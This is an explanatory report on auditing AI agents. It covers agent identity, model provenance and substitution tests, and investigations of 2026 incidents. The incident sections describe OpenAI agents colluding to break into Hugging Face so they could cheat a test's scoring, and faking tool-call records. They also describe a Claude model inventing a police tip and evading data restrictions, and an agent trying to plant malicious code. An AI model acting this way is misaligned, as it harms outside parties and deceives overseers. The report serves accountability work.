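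Much of the identity technology that already exists goes unused. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, told NIST that the identity technology agents rely on is still maturing "in its use and deployment". The buyer could stop sharing the clerk's login today, and until it does, neither side's proposals would make much difference.

### When a changed agent is still the same agent

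The buyer's agent will change after the buyer approves it. Somebody will rewrite its instructions, the provider will replace its model, and its memory will change every day. Somebody has to decide which changes produce a new agent before the auditor can establish the agent's payment history or whether the spring approval still applies.

*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes a method for checking how record systems in general decide whether two records refer to the same thing. A company declares a rule for this, and its software applies a rule of its own by assigning identifiers or merging records. The auditor groups the records under each rule and compares the groups.

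Say the buyer has four records of its agent: A as first approved, B with new instructions, C with a new model and D with a cleared memory. The buyer declares that all four describe one agent, because its owner and job never changed. But the login system issues a new identifier when the model changes:

Declared: {A, B, C, D}

Implemented: {A, B}, {C, D}

The pair (B, C) is a mismatch because the buyer declares the two records the same, but the software treats them as different. An auditor who searched for payments under the current identifier would miss every payment made before the model change. An ordinary check for contradictions would not catch this, because every log entry would be correct.

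For agents, the opposite mismatch may be more dangerous. A buyer might declare that a new model makes a new agent, which needs fresh approval, while the login system keeps the same identifier and token. The new model then pays invoices under the approval given to the old one. This system would pass Case's test, which fails a mechanism only for splitting what the company declares to be one thing. That makes sense for record systems, where another field may carry the missing distinction. An agent's auditor should check for both wrongful splitting and wrongful merging.

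A pass can also become a failure when the auditor learns more. If the buyer's register lists two purchasing agents, giving each its own identifier looks correct. But an old email may then show that the second agent is the first one after a move to another server. If the buyer's rule is that an agent keeps its identity when it moves, one agent wrongly has two identifiers.

Case's method checks whether the buyer follows its own rule, but the buyer still has to choose a sensible rule. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) translates descriptions of an agent into conditions on its prompt, memory, tool outputs and settings. The description "an agent that never pays a changed account without a phone call" could become three conditions: the rule is in the standing instructions, the March note is in the model's input, and the payment tool refuses changed accounts without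 an approval. An auditor with Tuesday's saved input and settings could check each one.

Otsuka and colleagues go further and define identity as the continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. Comparing the two is useful for finding faults. If the register describes an agent that pays only approved accounts, and it paid nine unapproved ones in March, the description is wrong or the agent is malfunctioning. But behaviour is a poor basis for deciding whether it is the same agent, because a company could then disown its agent's worst actions by arguing that an agent which behaved so differently must have been another one.

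The buyer would do better to keep one identifier for the agent as long as the same owner is responsible for it, and attach a version record. A change of model, instructions or tools would create a new version and trigger a new review. Memory changes too often for that, so the buyer could save dated copies and review only changes to entries that act as rules, such as the March note. The auditor could then follow the agent's whole history and see which versions someone had approved.

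### What an agent's identifier reveals about its user

Better identifiers help auditors, but they also help anyone who wants to track the people behind the agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. That instruction would reveal much more than a list of the airline sites they visited. If agents pass such instructions along to prove their authority, and use the same identifier everywhere, different services could combine what they know about the person.

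*Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, reports that two industry coalitions want standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the human who authorised it, so that shops can tell authorised agents from malicious bots. The coalitions also want this link to be verifiable and auditable.

Such a link doesn't have to reveal the user's identity to every service, because a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who the user is. Flanagan makes this point about authorisation in general. The payment company needs proof that the buyer allowed the payment, but not the clerk's name. It could receive a random reference, different from those given to other services, while the buyer keeps the list that links references to employees. The June version of Prasad and colleagues' draft includes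 options for disclosing the full chain of agents, part of it or only the current agent.

Hiding names this way makes the auditor dependent on whoever keeps the list. If the buyer lost the list, or altered it after the theft, the auditor could no longer use the payment company's records to find out who had authorised the payment. To let the auditor detect later changes, the buyer could deposit a signed digest of each entry with an outside party, including a random value in each digest so that nobody could guess the clerk's name from it.

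This works less well for individuals. A clerk can remain anonymous among the buyer's many employees, but a personal agent usually serves one person, so its identifier would reveal that person's habits even without a name attached. A personal agent therefore needs a different identifier for each service, and an investigator would need a legal reason to link the identifiers.

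## Model provenance: which model was running, and where did it come from?

A version record can trigger a new review only if the buyer learns that the model has changed. Suppose the buyer gets its purchasing agent's model from a software vendor under the name "ledger-latest". Last quarter the buyer tested the agent with 200 fake invoices, and it paid three wrongly. Since then the vendor has started sending some requests to a cheaper model when its computers are busy, but the buyer's log still shows "ledger-latest" for every request.

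The auditor needs to find out whether the vendor is serving the model it names, which earlier model the vendor built it from, and whether the weights, the vendor's hidden instructions or its safety filters have changed since the buyer's test. The auditor can't learn any of this from the name "latest", because the vendor can attach it to a different model at any time. A dated name such as "ledger-2026-08" is a firmer promise, but the buyer still has to trust the vendor to keep it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that can happen behind one name, including further training, compression, new hidden instructions and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers.

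### Signed model files

If the buyer ran the model on its own computers, it could check the files directly. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced free software for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The software works with models of any file format or size. The developer signs a digest of the files, and the buyer checks the files against that digest before loading the model.

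The buyer also has to check who signed the model, since a thief can tamper with a model and validly sign it with their own key. Developers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking the model specifies which identity should have signed it and which service vouches for that identity. Google (2023) explained that a tampered model would then either fail the check or be traceable to its signer.

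A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them, but it can't reveal a problem that was already there. If someone had planted training examples that taught the model to treat a certain phrase as proof of approval, the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model and every check would pass. Google recommended adding a record of how the developer built the model.

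*From Model to Trust*, a 2025 SciPy talk, proposed signing datasets as well. If someone later found that a dataset was poisoned, auditors could look up which models' records listed it. But an attacker could have poisoned the data before anyone signed it, and a signed dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files and no others. Testing the finished model is a weak substitute, since an auditor is unlikely to guess a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

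A buyer who receives only a model's answers cannot run any of these checks. The vendor could show the buyer a validly signed model and serve a different one.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often gave their family name, but gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or compression. They also usually followed a hidden instruction to claim another identity.

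Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the vendor and to a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that both give every possible answer with the same probability:

P(answer | prompt) = Q(answer | prompt)

In the main experiments, the auditor collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each side, 250 answers per side. The test then computes

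D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(vendor, vendor) − 2 × S(trusted, vendor)

where S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions contain the same token. If both sides run the same model, the vendor's answers resemble the trusted ones as much as they resemble each other, so D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sides a thousand times and recompute it. If only 12 shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.012, and an auditor using a 5% threshold would reject the null hypothesis.

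The threshold is also the false-alarm rate for an honest vendor. An auditor who runs an independent test every week at a 5% threshold has a 93% chance of wrongly flagging an honest vendor at least once in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), so auditors should run a second test after a rejection before accusing the vendor.

With 250 answers per side, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter threshold of 1%, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of the 11 may have served the right model in compressed form or with different settings. Only two of the nine companies disclosed such changes.

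Cai and colleagues showed how a vendor could get past such a test. When they replaced 20% of a large model's answers with answers from a compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. A vendor could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Unofficial resellers may serve a different model from the one they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 services that sold access to well-known models without documenting where the answers came from. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. In tests of 24 model offerings from three of the services, 11 (46%) looked like a different model from the one named. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each reseller.

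Some mismatches don't point to fraud. One offering sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o. A cheating reseller would have little reason to serve the larger model. In a controlled check with known models, the identification method wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test missed 19%. The buyer's vendor may also be more trustworthy than these resellers, most of which were run by anonymous individuals.

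### When only some requests go to another model

Two studies from October 2026 address partial substitution. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of options such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the frequencies of their choices help identify them. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source.

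Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, with one model in each pair answering every request under the other's name. The average evidence against each substitute was clearly stronger than against an honest service. For the four models they studied most closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

The test also flags changes other than a model swap. Adding instructions about how to answer, such as a request for lowercase text, made it flag an unchanged DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits. An auditor can therefore use the test to check whether anything has changed, but not to show that the vendor swapped the model.

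Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, examine answers to ordinary requests, which a vendor can't easily recognise as a test. The auditor runs the named model locally and calculates how surprising each of the vendor's answers is to it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is higher when an answer contains words that the named model gave a low probability. An honest vendor's settings tend to shift all answers' scores together, so the method first adjusts for any overall shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor flags the vendor if this count exceeds what the named model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

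In tests on 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows the chance of detecting a service that is sold as Qwen3.8-27B but sends 10% of ordinary requests to another model.

| Model that answers 10% of requests | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
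| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Mei and colleagues calibrated Gao and colleagues' test and another older one for the same range of honest settings. With short answers and 200 requests, neither test then had any power to detect 10% substitution. Even the new method almost never detected the previous release when the developer's own platform served it, so a pass can't rule out a quiet return to an older version. The method also requires the named model's weights, which a buyer of a closed model doesn't have.

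### Silent updates

A vendor that serves only one model can still change it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service.

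Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year. If changes were spread evenly, about one service in five would change within a quarter (1 − e^(−0.86/4) ≈ 19%). The rates ranged from none in OpenAI's 19 services to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. No provider confirmed a particular change. Two didn't reply, and two refused to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly.

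The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the responding services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities it needs. It is best used as a cheap signal for when the buyer should repeat its own tests.

Hidden instructions can matter as much as weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. A digest of the weights would have been the same before and after each change.

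### Do last quarter's tests still apply?

Repeating the 200 fake invoices would be a poor way for the buyer to notice the cheaper model. Suppose the cheaper model pays 12% of them wrongly and decides one payment in ten. The overall error rate would be

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.55%

The buyer would expect five wrong payments instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The buyer would need about 2,800 fake invoices in each round to have an 80% probability of detecting the increase.

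A fingerprint is cheaper, but "ledger-latest" is available only from the vendor, so the auditor has no independent copy to compare it with. The buyer should therefore have saved a reference during last quarter's test. Collecting the 5,000 answers would cost between 6 and 96 cents for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced.

If the vendor admits that it uses a fallback model and gives the auditor access to it, the auditor can estimate how often it answers. Say the original model picked the number 7 in 60% of answers to one question, the fallback picks it in 20%, and the service now picks it in 56%. The fallback's share π is then

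π = (0.60 − 0.56) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 10%

With 2,500 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 15%. With 250, it would include zero, so a test that reliably detects full substitution can be too small to measure partial substitution. Miao and colleagues combine all five questions in a similar calculation. In their simulations, the typical error was below two percentage points with 500 answers to each question. These estimates depend on the vendor routing test questions like any others. If the vendor uses the fallback only at busy times, the auditor has to send the questions during the agent's working hours.

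The auditor can tell the buyer that last quarter's result still applies to the original model, if the vendor can show that neither the model nor its instructions have changed. The result doesn't cover the whole service, because the vendor now also uses a fallback model. The buyer should test the fallback separately, then either accept the higher error rate or require the vendor to use the original model for every payment.

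The 10% share may also understate how much of the agent's work the fallback affects. If the agent calls the model ten times per invoice and the vendor routes each call independently, the fallback answers at least one call for about 65% of invoices (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A weaker fallback could misread the email even if the original model later decides to pay.

The share gives only a probability for Tuesday's payment. If the fake invoices are a fair guide to Tuesday's email, the chance that the fallback made the wrong decision is 0.1 × 12% / 2.55%, or about 47%. To find out, the auditor needs the vendor's record of which model answered that request. The buyer should ask the vendor to return the exact model version with every answer, and should save that version in the buyer's own log.

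### What the model descends from

The vendor may have built its model by further training a model another company released. This matters to the buyer because the new model can inherit the base model's weaknesses and licence terms. An auditing agent built on the same base could also have the same blind spots, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander give a lower grade to audits with undisclosed components.

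In March 2026, a user asked on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, whether the new Composer 2 model was a version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. People had noticed a Kimi model name in a web address. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed that it was, and said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model. Cursor later described its training method in a paper, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which covers the next version, still lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

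An auditor can't count on a leaked name to identify a model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another using only their outputs. The auditor gives the vendor's model and its suspected parent the same random text fragments and counts how often both continue with the same token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the auditor measures how often each of several control models agrees with the vendor's model. The null hypothesis for each control is that the suspected parent agrees with the vendor's model no more often than the control does.

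Suppose the vendor's model agrees with Kimi, the suspected parent, on 430 of 1,000 fragments and with the closest control on 310. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is more than five standard errors. The auditor concludes that the models are related only if the vendor's model agrees significantly more with Kimi than with any control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

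Across two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and the test found 80–90% of those that existed. An auditor should therefore seek other evidence before accusing a vendor. Two medical models could agree because they learned from similar texts, and heavy retraining could hide a model's real parent. The models tested had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't test vendors that try to avoid detection.

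Access to the weights allows stronger tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started training from separately randomised weights. Its tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairings of 21 open models. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) can distinguish a model that reuses another's weights from one that only learned to imitate its answers, but it can't determine which of two related models came first. An auditor looking for shared blind spots should also compare the models' behaviour, since a model that imitates another may have learned its mistakes.

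These methods haven't solved the problem even for open weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) finds that existing approaches can fail in many comparisons between related models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to confirm the lineage a developer reports, but the method needs more access than an ordinary customer has.

Identifying a model's family doesn't identify its exact version. In August, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) correctly traced an anonymous preview model called Ox Alpha to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 line before the company revealed it. The released version's stated input limit was about 1.3 million tokens, up from one million in the preview, so a buyer who had tested the preview would have had to test again.

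### Secrecy and frequent updates

Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and hidden instructions may reveal how a safety filter works. Vendors also need to update quickly. If someone discovers a phrase that makes the agent pay any invoice, the buyer wouldn't want the vendor to wait a month for an audit before blocking it.

A vendor can commit to a version without revealing it, by publishing a digest:

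C = H(weights ‖ instructions ‖ filters ‖ r)

Here r is a secret random number that prevents outsiders from testing guesses against C. The vendor publishes a new C with every update, in a log that it can't alter without detection, and puts the version number on each answer. In a dispute, the vendor can show the files and r to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor recomputes C, and a match with the logged value shows that these are the files the vendor committed to at the time. An emergency fix needs no advance approval, because the vendor can publish the new C as it releases the fix.

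This answers most of the secrecy objection, but a dishonest vendor could commit to one model and serve another. Attestation can rule this out if the hardware check covers the model itself. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a vendor prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. But Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that needs several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for an agent that calls its model ten times per invoice.

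Frequent updates still make extra work for the buyer. A digest can't show how large a change was, so a corrected typo in the instructions looks the same as a new model. The buyer could rerun its fake invoices automatically for each version and ask the vendor to state what kind of change it made. A vendor that updates every day could also offer a version that stays unchanged for three months, except for urgent security fixes, and the buyer could use it for payments.

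## What investigators of agent incidents could establish

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems, and investigators had to explain those actions from whatever records existed. Most of these agents were being tested or were in use inside the company that built them, so the cases can't show how often a customer's purchasing agent would misbehave. Unlike the invented Tuesday example, though, they show how far an investigator can get with real records.

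### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

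The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve in the required way. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat, rather than to steal answers. Written reasoning can misrepresent why a model acted, but the agents' messages to each other point to the same motive.

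At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limits of this set, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To test whether anything was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They estimated that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set contained only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

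Some evidence was lost when OpenAI replaced an internal system after an outage on 4 July, erasing the messages that earlier agents had been leaving through it. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. The surviving transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

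The records weren't fully trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some tool calls, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, even the second-lowest grade of evidence requires logs that the agent cannot edit, and these transcripts didn't fully meet that requirement.

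The three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second review by the same model suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR found no sign that the model was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

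An audit that relied on such a reviewer would get the lowest grade for substrate independence. But METR could not have done the work in the time available without it, and the findings are far more detailed than a manual sample would have produced. The low grade is a reason to check the summaries, especially the reassuring ones, but not to discard the report.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report marks. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. METR admits that it made some drafting decisions to help keep developers willing to invite outsiders, but it stands by its conclusions.

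### What Hugging Face could see from its side

Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had its own logs and help from outside forensic specialists. It recovered 17,613 actions, the first from 9 July, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted. According to Dubach, the whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half.

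A victim with good logs can therefore reconstruct much of an incident without the developer's help. It cannot see the agents' reasoning or the messages they exchanged outside its systems. Hugging Face could count the agents' actions, but investigating why hundreds of them had joined in required access to OpenAI's transcripts.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the technical side, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR did not check the report's claims. A reader who wants the whole story has to combine accounts from OpenAI (whose agents carried out the attack), the company they attacked and investigators OpenAI had invited.

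### A false tip that went unnoticed for 81 days

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which includes a made-up memory of someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a perpetrator.

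Anthropic investigated the case itself and published it in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude ran commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It left out some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the cases.

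The police could check their own records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

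Both sides had a record of the tip throughout those 81 days, so more logging would not have helped unless somebody had reviewed the logs. An auditor would split the delay at the date Anthropic found the tip, because better monitoring shortens the part before that date and a notification deadline shortens the part after it. EU privacy law, for instance, gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, counted from when they become aware of it.

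The auditor would also have trouble choosing a criterion. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A program that checked the transcript against those instructions might have found no violation, even though a person would have seen at once that nobody should send police an invented witness statement.

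### Finding the right transcripts

Anthropic had already learned that a search can easily miss an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

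Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic noticed them only while gathering records for METR in August. They contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first pass flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

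That conclusion did not rule out milder incidents, such as the Philadelphia tip that Anthropic reported a month later. The conclusion also depends on one Claude model detecting another's misconduct. A reliable record of which test runs could reach the internet would have narrowed the search before any model had to judge a transcript. The equivalent for the buyer is a list of every session in which the agent could move money, kept separately from the agent's own logs.

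### Replaying an incident to test its cause

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own agent incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to the technical paper, as quoted by Willison, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two security challenges. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

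In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI could see from the transcripts what the model did, but was unsure how far it had understood that the project's maintainer was a real person. If the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, clearer information might have stopped it.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the attack. An investigator could test whether the model did so because it didn't realize that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The test would use a replay like the one for the false memory entry, and the investigator would tell the model this fact in half the runs. If the model attacked about as often in those runs as in the others, the misunderstanding would be an unlikely cause, unless the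 model didn't believe the investigator.

A model might also behave better in a replay because it recognised that it was being tested. An auditor who replayed Tuesday's payment with a dummy payment tool would have to watch for this.

A replay requires the original scenario and access to the model. METR couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Locking away such a model is reasonable, but investigators then need supervised access to test anything beyond the transcripts. AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it was investigating an incident that had started on its own systems.

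### What outside victims can obtain

The joint US guidance of October lists collecting, retaining and analysing evidence as the first of two practices for the response stage, ahead of shutting down unwanted activity and of recovery. The order matters because a repair can destroy messages an investigator needs, as OpenAI's replacement of its internal system shows. The guidance also includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, and to partner with independent auditors in advance.

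Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies did consider victims, so this is too strong if it means the guidance ignores them. But the practices are voluntary, and a victim can't use them to demand a developer's records. A reporting channel is also of little use to someone who doesn't know an agent was involved. For example, the Philadelphia police could hardly have reported a message that looked like ordinary spam.

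Suppose the bearings supplier is still owed its €18,400. The supplier can search its own mailbox for the request to change accounts, but it needs the buyer's copy of the email to find out whether a thief faked the supplier's address or broke into its mailbox. The buyer could agree in advance to preserve such evidence and share the parts that concern the supplier. The buyer could also put a reference number and a contact address on every message its agent sends. A recipient could then report a strange message, and the buyer could find the session it came from without searching every transcript.

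### What METR asks for

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that in July METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR wants these investigations to explain what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

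The OpenAI investigation met only part of this. METR says the agreement left out three subjects from its earlier proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Investigating these would require records from other incidents, access to the model and information about its training, none of which a customer could supply.

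A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong would go further and give investigators access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, backed by laws that compel companies to grant it if they refuse. METR admits that concern about being invited back affected its drafting, and investigators with such powers wouldn't have that concern. However, companies might write down less if they expected an outsider to read it. A duty to keep specified records would reduce that risk.

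### What carries over to a customer's agent

The Hugging Face and AISI cases happened under conditions that few customers would create. The agents were taking hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once, some for days. METR thinks OpenAI's normal filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

The October cases are closer to the buyer's situation because they arose from everyday work such as searching the web and filling in forms. A Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures, but that Anthropic believes ambiguous tasks also come up every day in real use. If the finance manager told the purchasing agent to "sort out" a supplier's missing tax number, the agent might submit an invented one to a government website.

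A buyer investigating an incident would have much less evidence than METR had. OpenAI gave METR unredacted transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, but let it publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of that reasoning. A buyer may never see any raw reasoning, but it can still save what it sent to the model, what the model returned and what its tools did.

### The missing evidence that mattered most

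| Case | Most important gap | View it supports most |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Evidence outside OpenAI's chosen scope, and a reviewer that didn't share a model with the agents | Grading independence |
| Philadelphia | A link between the model's transcript and the police record | Extending existing controls |
| Anthropic's four security cases | A list of the runs with internet access | Better records |
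| AISI | What the model believed about its target | Better records, because a replay depends on them |

Investigators more often lacked a complete list of what the agents had done outside their permitted area than detail about any one action. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts and still overlooked an incident for months. METR had to go back to OpenAI twice before it had most of the relevant agents. A complete list would have to record which outside systems each agent could reach and which it contacted, and the agents must not be able to change the list.

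The table understates the value of ordinary controls. AISI monitored network traffic, a method much older than language models, and discovered its incident within about three days of the first unsanctioned activity. An approval step for outgoing forms could have stopped the Philadelphia tip. But METR could not have used either control to check whether it had the right transcripts, or whether it could trust a summary written by one of the models under investigation.

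## Why existing audit standards stop short of agents spread across several organisations

Hugging Face could count the actions OpenAI's agents took on its systems, but it needed OpenAI's transcripts to find out why they took them. The buyer would have the same difficulty explaining a single payment. Even if it made every improvement discussed so far, logging each memory lookup, saving each tool definition and giving its agent its own identity, its records would cover only its own systems. Five other companies hold the rest of the evidence about what happened on Tuesday.

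### Six sets of records for one payment

The retention periods in this table are invented, like the companies, but they are realistic.

| Organisation | What it holds about Tuesday | Kept for | Its identifier | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Email, memory lookup, tool definitions, model's text, tool calls | 12 months | Session number, trace identifier | Its records end at each outside call |
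| Mail provider | Sending server, delivery time | 90 days | Message identifier | Nowhere, until it deletes the record |
| Model provider | Input, output and model version for each request | 30 days | Request number | The buyer's program never saved the request numbers |
| Payment company | Token, account, amount, time | 5 years | Payment reference | It replaces the buyer's trace identifier with its own |
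| Bookkeeping firm | Receipt, filing agent's memory and tool calls | 6 months | Task number | Its log omits the buyer's trace identifier |
| Bookkeeping firm's model provider | Input and output of the filing agent | 30 days | Request number | The buyer has no contract with it and may not know its name |

The shortest retention periods obstruct an audit the most. The buyer's agent paid on the day the email arrived, but the supplier's terms allow thirty days, so the supplier has no reason to complain before day 31. By then both model providers have deleted their records, so nobody can check which model version answered on Tuesday. The buyer could have asked its provider to keep its records, but it didn't yet know it had lost money.

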